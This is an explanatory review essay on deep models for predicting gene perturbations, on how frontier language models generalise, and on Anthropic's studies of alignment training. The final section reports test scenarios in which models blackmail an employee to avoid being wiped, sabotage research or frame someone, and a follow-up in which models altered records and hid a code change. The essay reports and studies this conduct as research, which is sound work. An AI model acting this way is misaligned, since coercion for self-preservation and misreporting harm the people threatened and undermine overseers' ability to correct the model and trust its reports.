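In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers give each cell a guide RNA that directs the CRISPR machinery to a chosen gene. CRISPR interference suppresses the gene, though not always completely, and CRISPR activation raises its expression. Control cells get a guide that matches no gene. The researchers then measure the RNA of each cell separately. The effect of suppressing gene X on any gene is that gene's average expression in the cells with a guide for X, minus its average in the control cells. Cells get their guides by chance rather than by inheritance, so linkage disequilibrium cannot confound the result.

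The models in this field take as input the expression of unperturbed cells and the identity of the target gene, rather than DNA sequences, and predict the expression of all the other genes. GEARS uses a database of which genes take part in the same biological processes. Others, such as scGPT and scFoundation, are foundation models, which are first trained on data from millions of single cells, mostly unperturbed. Their developers hope that a network can learn how genes control one another from which ones rise and fall together. In Pearl's terms, the developers want to answer questions about intervention with a model that has mostly learned associations.

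### Adding two effects, or predicting the average

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other networks (GEARS and CPA). Geneformer, UCE and scBERT needed an extra linear layer to predict the effects of perturbing genes. The researchers also asked the models' developers to review the code used in the tests.

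The first test used an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in K562 leukaemia cells. The team fine-tuned the models on all the single activations and half the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The simplest baseline predicted no change from the control cells. The other added the two single effects:

prediction for A and B together = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

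where y is a gene's expression on a logarithmic scale. If a gene measures 5 in control cells, 6 when A is active and 7 when B is active, the prediction for both is 8. This baseline uses no data on pairs, but every deep model had a substantially larger error.

Adding effects cannot reveal interactions between genes, which are a main reason for testing pairs. If the gene in the example measures 7 with both A and B active, the two effects partly cancel (buffering), and if it measures 9, they reinforce each other (synergy). Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model identified them better than the no-change baseline. In the example, that baseline predicts 5, far below the sum of 8, so it counts as predicting buffering. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and most of those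 predictions were wrong.

To test predictions for single genes that were absent from the perturbation training data, the team used CRISPR interference experiments in K562 and in RPE1, a line of human retinal cells. Whichever gene was targeted, the simplest baseline predicted the average expression over all the perturbations in the training set. None of the deep models consistently beat it. For most measured genes, scGPT's predictions hardly varied between perturbations.

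The team then tested whether the networks had learned anything useful that their output layers failed to use. They fitted a linear model that describes each measured gene and each target gene with a short list of numbers, and took some of these lists from the deep models. With them, the linear model did as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS. However, the lists from scGPT and scFoundation were not consistently better than lists calculated from the training data alone. Data on the same kind of intervention in another cell line did improve predictions consistently. Lists from K562 experiments improved predictions for RPE1, and the reverse, while data from millions of unperturbed cells had helped little by comparison.

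### What perturbed cells have in common

Switching off one gene leaves most others nearly unchanged. Any model that predicts each gene's normal activity will therefore achieve a high correlation between predicted and measured expression across all genes. Enformer's cross-gene correlation was high for the same reason. Researchers try to avoid this problem with Pearson delta, which correlates predicted and measured changes in expression relative to control cells. But perturbed cells also tend to change in similar ways whichever gene is switched off, so a model can raise its Pearson delta by predicting that common response.

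Here are two perturbations and four measured genes, with invented changes from the control cells.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off X | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Switching off Y | +1 | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| Average of the two | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

The average response has a correlation of 0.89 with either response. A model that swapped the responses to X and Y would still score 0.6. If we first subtract the average from the predicted and actual responses, the actual response to X becomes +1, −1, +1, −1. The model predicts the opposite, so its correlation falls to −1.

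Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, examined this problem in ten datasets. For new single-gene perturbations, predicting the average response gave a higher Pearson delta than CPA, GEARS and scGPT in all ten. They measured the common response by the cosine similarity between each perturbation's effect and the average effect, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.76 in a dataset of genes chosen for their role in one stress response, but 0.32 in a genome-wide K562 screen. Across the datasets, this similarity correlated strongly with the models' scores, at 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS.

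Part of the common response is real biology. In RPE1, 46% of the perturbed cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of the control cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute this to damaged chromosomes, which make RPE1 cells stop dividing. A model that predicts this arrest is predicting a real effect of switching off many genes. But someone choosing which gene to switch off needs to know how the genes' effects differ.

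Systema therefore measures changes from the average of the perturbed cells instead of the control cells. By this measure, all the methods had low correlations for new single-gene perturbations, with scGPT slightly ahead. The team also tested whether each predicted profile was closer to the correct measured profile than to those of other perturbations. On average the models barely beat the constant prediction, but scGPT did better for genes involved in core processes such as making proteins. It could also partly tell which perturbations would make chromosomes unstable (auROC 0.73). Measuring changes from the control cells had therefore inflated the models' scores and hidden what scGPT had learned about specific perturbations.

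Even with the new reference, the correlation does not reflect the strength of an effect, and it works poorly for perturbations that do very little.

### When a better prediction gets a worse score

A metric can also underrate a good model. Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that this explains most of the negative results. They propose testing each metric before using it to evaluate models. The metric should give a low score to a negative control, such as the average response, and a high score to a positive control, a prediction known to be good. If the two scores are close, the metric cannot show whether a model is better than the average.

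A second measurement of the same perturbation seems an obvious positive control, but it can lose to the average. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, derive the reason. Let S be the squared size of the perturbation's specific effect, Vq the noise in the repeat and Vy the noise in the measurement that serves as the answer. For a prediction that moves a fraction a of the way from the average to the repeat, the expected squared error is

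(1 − a)²S + a²Vq + Vy

Suppose S is 1 and both noise terms are 4. The average (a = 0) has an error of 5, while the repeat of the actual experiment (a = 1) has an error of 8. The best mixture (a = 0.2) only lowers the error to 4.8. With data this noisy, a model could capture much of the specific effect and still have almost the same error as the average. Miller and colleagues use a positive control called an interpolated duplicate and introduce the dynamic range fraction, which measures how well a metric is calibrated.

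In a test of 13 metrics on 14 datasets, mean squared error and Pearson delta were often poorly calibrated, while rank-based metrics and those that weight genes were consistently better. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat linear baselines and baselines that predict the average or the control cells. For pairs of genes, some also beat the baseline that adds the two genes' separate effects.

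Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that the weights give more influence to genes that respond strongly to the perturbation. If 20 of 1,000 genes change by 2 units and the rest stay the same, a model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 20 × 2², or 80. A second model predicts all 20 changes correctly but is off by 0.3 on each of the other 980 genes, so its error is 980 × 0.3², or about 88. Unweighted error ranks the first model higher, even though it found none of the changes. Scoring only the 20 genes that changed puts the second model ahead, with an error of 0 against 80.

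Still, the second model's 980 small errors matter to someone who wants to know which genes will *not* change, and heavy weights would hide those errors. The choice of weights depends partly on how a biologist plans to use the prediction.

The reply also doesn't answer every comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. When they repeated their analysis of gene pairs using only the genes whose expression changed most, the deep models still did worse than adding the two genes' separate effects. Miller and colleagues' results are good evidence that deep models have some skill that the usual metrics miss. But the average response contains no information about which gene was the target, so beating it is a modest achievement.

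### Lessons from a public contest

Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run two rounds of a Virtual Cell Challenge. In the first, entrants predicted the effects of suppressing genes in human embryonic stem cells, and Arc scored them on three metrics. One was the average absolute error over all genes, on which almost every model did worse than the baseline, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The rules did not penalise scores below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

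One of these, the perturbation discrimination score, ranked how close a predicted response was to the correct one compared with the responses to other perturbations. It measured closeness by adding up absolute differences, and entrants found that they could raise their scores by exaggerating. If v is the predicted change, y a measured change and c a large multiplier, then

Σ|c·vᵢ − yᵢ| = c Σ|vᵢ| − Σ sign(vᵢ)·yᵢ

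once every exaggerated prediction is larger than the measured change. The first term is the same for every candidate y, so only the second affects the ranking, and it uses only the predicted directions. A team could thus avoid the penalty for getting sizes wrong. Some transformations even gave random data better scores than the top models, gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reported while the contest was still running.

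The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a deep network with simple statistics, including how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression method first described in 1970 finished 15th. Arc added a separate prize for the best average rank over seven metrics, and a neural network from Altos Labs won it.

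Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the second round, which used six metrics and a harder task. Entrants received only unperturbed cells from lines they had not seen perturbed, though they could train on any other data. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the results, which Arc announced in November. Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with 0.4399 points, and two independent researchers who used only published experiments came second with 0.3348. The top five teams all started with the measured effects of switching off the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them to the new cells. This was usually possible because public K562 data covered 277 of the 300 target genes.

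The predictions were also too uniform across cell lines. In the validation round, the ten best models' predicted responses to a given perturbation had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between cell lines, whereas the measured similarity was 0.55. AlphaGenome had a related weakness with mutations. The contest models also predicted too many changes. A perturbation typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but the median in Illumina's predictions was about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models do not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

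### Where the dispute stands

By late 2026, the evidence supported a more limited claim than either side's titles suggest. Huang, Yang and colleagues compared simple learned models with the average response on target genes absent from the training data. Their main score is the percentage of the 100 most strongly affected genes whose direction of change is predicted correctly. In RPE1 cells, one model that used information about the target gene's protein beat the average by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), or about two more genes out of 100. In K562 cells it had no advantage. They also found that shuffling the predictions among the genes leaves some common metrics unchanged, so a high score on those metrics does not show that a model picked the right genes.

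A larger improvement followed on 1 December. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Google DeepMind and its partners, trained on 564 million single-cell profiles. CellGemma learns to predict how a response differs from the population average, so predicting the shared part of the response does not improve its training score. Over 32 tests on genes, drugs and other interventions, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. For new genes in K562, its correlation with measured changes was 0.45, against 0.34 for the average. In RPE1 the figures were closer, at 0.60 and 0.56.

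CellGemma improved on new targets, whereas fine-tuning Enformer on differences between people had not helped with new genes. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but CellGemma was trained on 15,905 deliberate interventions rather than on the variants people happen to carry.

Wang and colleagues also tested predictions in the laboratory. They used CellGemma to search for compounds that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise. None of the compounds were in the training or evaluation data. Some made the cancer cells display more GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill them, although the effects varied between cell lines.

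### Drugs that should no longer fit

Chemists have run a similar test on models that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, altered the site where the protein CDK2 binds ATP, a molecule that cells use as fuel. In one version they replaced the amino acids around the site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. AlphaFold 3 and similar models still tended to place ATP in its old position. The models always have to place the molecule somewhere, so their output could not show that ATP no longer binds, and the expected result was based on chemical reasoning rather than measurement. But if a model had learned why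 ATP binds there, its prediction should have changed much more when the site was lost.

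## Frontier language models on altered and new problems

When Masters and colleagues rebuilt a protein so that ATP should no longer fit, the models' predictions hardly changed. Researchers can test a language model similarly, by altering a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Such tests exposed many failures in the models of 2023 to 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 do much better and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. But they still fail some questions that most people find easy, especially questions about pictures.

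### Changing the question

In a school math problem, Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 5 pencils, and has 43 left. The answer is still 43 if Maya is renamed Omar or if the problem mentions that three of the boxes are blue. With 6 boxes, the same method gives 67. But if each of the original 4 boxes is half empty, the answer falls to 19.

A model that had memorised the original answer would fail if the numbers changed. One that had learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third would still answer correctly with new names and numbers, but it would fail when a clause changed what the numbers meant. A tester needs both the irrelevant clause and the changed premise, because a model that ignored every added clause would always pass the first test and fail the second.

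*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known early study of this kind, turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The same model's accuracy varied from one set of versions to the next and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. When one question asked how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentioned that five of the last day's kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five from the total.

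Those models are now two years old, and a newer test suggests that current ones handle a changed premise well, at least when it is stated plainly. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests how models behave in everyday interactions between people and robots. One part gives the model explicit norms for the situation, and a second version of that part reverses them. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model passed an episode under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed norms. A model that relied on what people usually want would have passed one version and failed the other. The count excludes episodes that a model failed under the original norms, so it measures consistency rather than overall success.

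### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams for people rely on this pattern, and that it may not hold for language models.

Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept. An interpretation f marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which form a small set F_h. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haikus incorrectly, so a few questions can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set S of such questions a keystone. If a person's interpretation agrees with f* on all of S, it must be f*.

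A language model's possible interpretations form another set, F_l. If F_l contains an interpretation that agrees with f* on S but differs from it elsewhere, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept. The team calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. Cross-gene correlation has the same weakness when it is used to test whether a model has learned causal mechanism.

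To find out how common this is, the team asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the team then asked it to use that concept.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
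| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit a text so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns differ for the first task because Mancoridis and colleagues multiplied that task's error rate by two, so that a score of 1 corresponds to guessing.

Another test measured whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate query, had to say which it was. The score is again twice the error rate, so GPT-4o's 0.64 means that it contradicted itself in nearly a third of cases. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, so consistency did not guarantee that a model could use a concept.

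The evidence that these failures differ from human ones is weaker. The team judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but did not report human scores on the same tasks. In a further analysis, they credited a model with understanding a concept only if it answered all ten additional questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet this standard for only about 35% of concepts.

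More recent models show a smaller gap between knowing a concept and applying it. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) separates questions that require recall from those that require applying an idea. In middle-school questions about forces and motion, average accuracy was 97% for recall and 86% for application, while for energy both were 95%. Across the four areas of physical science, the averages were about 96% and 91%. The questions aren't comparable in difficulty to the literary and game-theory tasks, so these figures don't measure how much models have improved, but they show that a model can define and apply many school concepts almost equally well.

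### Right once and right sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the exam's main score, which requires consistency within a family. Part or all of such a drop can come from simple arithmetic, so the drop alone is not enough to conclude that the variants exposed a shortcut.

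*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it will give n correct answers in a row with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.97 and n = 16, this is only 0.61. For n = 5 it is 0.86, which matches the reported average almost exactly, but only by coincidence.

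A model that used no shortcuts but slipped at random on 3% of answers would therefore score 61%. The leading models scored much higher. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have scored 70% over 16 answers, but it scored 92.4%.

Its errors must therefore cluster on certain questions. Suppose a model nearly always misses one particular question in each of 16 of the 136 families and gets everything else right. It would answer about 97% of questions correctly on a single try and pass about 88% of the families, close to what the five best models achieved.

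*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found similar clustering in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The team collected 50 answers to every question in six benchmarks and randomly split each question's answers into two groups of 25. Questions with high accuracy in one group usually had high accuracy in the other, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 on every benchmark. The model's chance of answering correctly is therefore largely a stable property of the question.

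When a model repeatedly makes the same error on a question, the error has a cause, but that cause may not be a shortcut. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of the wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. A model that miscounts steaming mugs may have understood the question but misperceived the image. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped far less with visual questions than with text, as one would expect if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts.

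The exam's scores also understate how reliably models answer ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the five best models.

Inconsistency still matters. At 97% accuracy per step, a task that needs 23 correct steps will fail more often than it succeeds, unless someone or something catches the errors. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, while the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

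### Questions about cause and effect

Only two of the exam's 136 families concern causes, so it barely tests causal reasoning. Two older benchmarks test it directly. In one, models must infer causes from correlations, and in the other they must calculate the effects of known causes.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the first, Corr2Cause, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If nothing outside these three variables influences more than one of them, and no effects cancel exactly, then A and B must both cause C. If C caused both of them, or if A influenced B through C, A and B would be correlated.

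The 17 models in the study did little better than guessing. Further training on questions of this type raised their scores considerably, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The models had learned to answer questions in the familiar wording without learning a general method. Similarly, when Rastogi and colleagues retrained Enformer on personal genomes, it improved at familiar genes but not at new ones.

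*CLadder: Assessing Causal Reasoning in Language Models* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the second benchmark, a set of about 10,000 questions covering all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each question states in words which variables affect which and gives the necessary probabilities, and the model has to calculate a yes-or-no answer. GPT-4 got about 62% right, or about 70% when the prompt led it through the steps, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

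These scores are weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer. In more recent tests, it can be difficult to tell whether a model has misunderstood a cause or misread a picture. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of visual questions. One question is whether certain chains in a picture of horses pulling ploughs are carrying the plough's drag weight. The chains are taut, so they are carrying it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that the chains hang slack and carry no load.

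Elorian classifies this as a question about "mechanistic causality", but the causal part of the models' answer is correct, since a slack chain carries no load. The models seem to have misjudged the picture. Asking them again after telling them that the chains are taut would help show whether the error lies in reading the picture or in causal reasoning. All nine answers contained the same mistake, so the errors were not independent. However, Elorian chose this example for display, and one picture is not enough to estimate how often models make such errors.

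### Research problems without published answers

A model that relied on familiar patterns should do badly at research, where the answer isn't in the training data. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 right. Each model took the test only once, and the 95% interval for a score of 49 out of 50 is about 90% to almost 100%.

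The specialists often wrote problems by taking a calculation from a recent paper and changing a parameter or condition, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem was to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in four-dimensional spacetime. The published calculation was for five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, while Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 adapted the formulas correctly.

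Opus made a similar mistake on a different problem. It took the starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data specified in the prompt. Without web access, it used the right data. A familiar source can therefore mislead even a very capable model, just as the irrelevant clause about kiwis misled the weaker models of 2024.

Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The results therefore don't show that the models derive everything from basic laws. But memory alone could not supply the answers, because changing a condition usually changes the equations that follow from it. Solving such a problem requires identifying which parts of a published argument depend on the condition.

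Several of Astra's answers also provide direct evidence that it was not reproducing solutions it had seen. The team at first marked these answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers matched the experts' corrected solutions. The team cannot rule out leaks altogether, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, but a leaked solution would have contained the error.

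The grading covered only final answers, so a model could in principle reach a correct one through invalid reasoning, though this is unlikely to happen often when the answer is a long decimal number. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, examines derivations as well as final answers. In 43 of its problems, a changed condition may invalidate relations from the source paper, and the solver has to check which still hold.

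Astra missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. It reverses the direction of the others by giving a curve and asking for a differential equation that would produce it. The orbit model failed at a similar task, finding a law from the motion it produces. However, the problem also involves a play on the terms in the prompt, and one failure is little evidence for a general conclusion.

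### What a new proof implies

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch of First Proof, a test of AI's usefulness to mathematicians (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In September OpenAI released a proof that settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. It showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down after a finite time.

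AI agents have also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns a grid where each pair of neighbouring points is connected with probability p. An infinite connected cluster appears when p is above some critical value. Under the conjecture, no such cluster exists when p is exactly at that value, in two or more dimensions. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, so an expert's hints can't explain all of these successes.

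A proof must cover every case its theorem describes, including cases nobody has examined. The Navier–Stokes and percolation proofs also have formal versions whose steps a computer can check. A rule that works only in familiar cases would fail that check. So these systems can produce reasoning that, unlike a shortcut, holds far outside their training examples.

But the check applies only to the finished proof. A system may try many faulty arguments before it finds one that works, and the checker filters out the faulty ones, so the proof doesn't show how often the model's first idea is right. In Humanity's First Exam, nothing filters the answers, so every error counts. This is one reason the same generation of models can settle a Millennium Prize problem but miscount the mugs in a picture.

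Mathematics also has the advantage over gene regulation that its definitions and axioms determine whether a proof is valid, so a model can in principle find one by reasoning alone. In the earlier example of two DNA features, P and M, that always occur together, a model could not work out from the training data alone which feature raises expression and which lowers it. It would need new data or biological knowledge from elsewhere. A language model's success at proofs is therefore good evidence that it can work out the consequences of known rules, but weaker evidence that it would find unknown rules in ambiguous data.

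### How a language model adds

Correct answers alone don't reveal how a model arrived at them. For simple arithmetic, researchers have looked inside the network to find out.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied several models, including Llama 3 8B. They examined the parts of the network that determine the answer to a short sum and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, but nothing like the column addition taught in schools. One neuron may be active when the first number lies in a certain range, another when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern a little more likely, and the correct answer usually gets the most support. Switching off the neurons that matched a given sum made the model less accurate on it, which shows that the model was using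 them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a related process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9.

The two paths together can give the exact answer, though neither does alone. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. Of those ten consecutive numbers, only 95 ends in 5. If the estimate allowed anything from 84 to 98, both 85 and 95 would fit, and the model might be off by ten.

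Some of these rules always hold, so they aren't shortcuts. For example, a positive whole number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, however unfamiliar the numbers are. The estimate of size is more likely to fail, because its error must shrink relative to the sum as the numbers get larger. Partial rules can therefore combine into a method that is correct over one range and fails outside it, and a test confined to that range won't reveal the failure.

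Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model reuses its last-digit rule in text that contains no explicit sum. The same internal feature was active when the model had to work out a journal volume's year from the volume number.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the two numbers, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. This is a correct way to add, but the network had used a different method. In the potemkin tests, models gave correct definitions and then applied them wrongly, whereas here Claude's answer was also correct. A model's own account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, whether or not its answers are right.

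Both studies examined models much weaker than today's, on sums short enough to answer in a single step. The agents in the physics test could write and run programs, so part of the mechanism behind their answers was ordinary code. Anyone can read that code and rerun it with a changed input, without looking inside the network.

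## Alignment training judged by test scores and by audits

Developers use alignment training to give language models lasting dispositions, such as honesty under pressure, that should guide them even in situations nobody anticipated. But developers can only observe what a model does in the situations they test. If a model's score on a behaviour test improves, it may have acquired the disposition, or it may only have learned how to act in situations like those in the test.

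*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training at Anthropic. Some produced nearly the same test score but different behaviour elsewhere.

### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that it will soon be wiped and that Kyle, the employee carrying out the wipe, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

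Kutasov and colleagues use the term honeypot for a scenario that gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Their main score is the average rate of harmful actions in three honeypots, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time.

The team ran most of its experiments on Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or on versions of them from before any alignment training. Both models' training text was gathered before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have included discussion of the scenario.

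Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the honeypots it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name should make no difference to whether sabotage is acceptable, so this result suggests that the safe behavior learned in training depended partly on the model playing a character called Claude.

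### The same refusals with different reasons

The team tried to fix the problem by training the model on cases like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave. Training on these responses helped surprisingly little.

The team then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and working within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The model again refused to take the harmful action in every example, but it more often discussed its values and explained why the action would be wrong.

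| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Text, in tokens (word pieces) | Harmful actions in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model declines and explains | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

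The results were similar when the team cut each data set to 8,000 examples, so differences in size don't explain the pattern.

A refusal without an explanation is consistent with many rules. A model that declines to blackmail Kyle might be following a rule against blackmail, a rule against using private emails, or a habit of ignoring anything outside its assigned task. These rules lead to the same action in the training examples but different actions elsewhere, much like the DNA features P and M, which always occur together. An explanation eliminates some of them. This is an interpretation of the result, though, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

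The most surprising result is in the last row of the table. In these training examples, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. Yet this training matched the best result from training on test-like dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much text.

The quality of the advice mattered far more than its subject. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to better match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the trained model still took the harmful action 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training.

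### Results of the separate audits

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like dilemmas. So two models that scored about 1% on the honeypots behaved differently in the audit, which is what D'Amour and colleagues mean by underspecification.

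Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

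The honeypots were not a fully independent test of the advice data either. The team tried many data sets and used the honeypot scores to decide which to develop further, so the test influenced the training even though none of the advice resembled it. This selection can hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it makes the audit the better evidence that the training carried over. The audit was an older version of Anthropic's own and covers a limited list of failures.

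### Documents and stories

The team also tried training without conversations. It had language models write documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well, then trained on these the way a model first learns from ordinary text. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts as well as its actions.

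Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In a separate experiment on a small model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good responses.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check, Kutasov and colleagues compared many trained versions and found that those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This is encouraging, but training on more documents could improve both recall and behavior without one causing the other. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference persisted even in Opus 4.5, so the training had not fully led the model to answer as the Claude described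 in the documents.

### How often does alignment training carry over?

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who leads interpretability research at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on some data generalized well, while training on most of the data they first tried did not.

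After scores on the original blackmail test had improved, Anthropic ran a follow-up in simulated workplaces and found that models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. This is further evidence that the improvement was narrow, because a low blackmail rate is of little use in predicting such actions.

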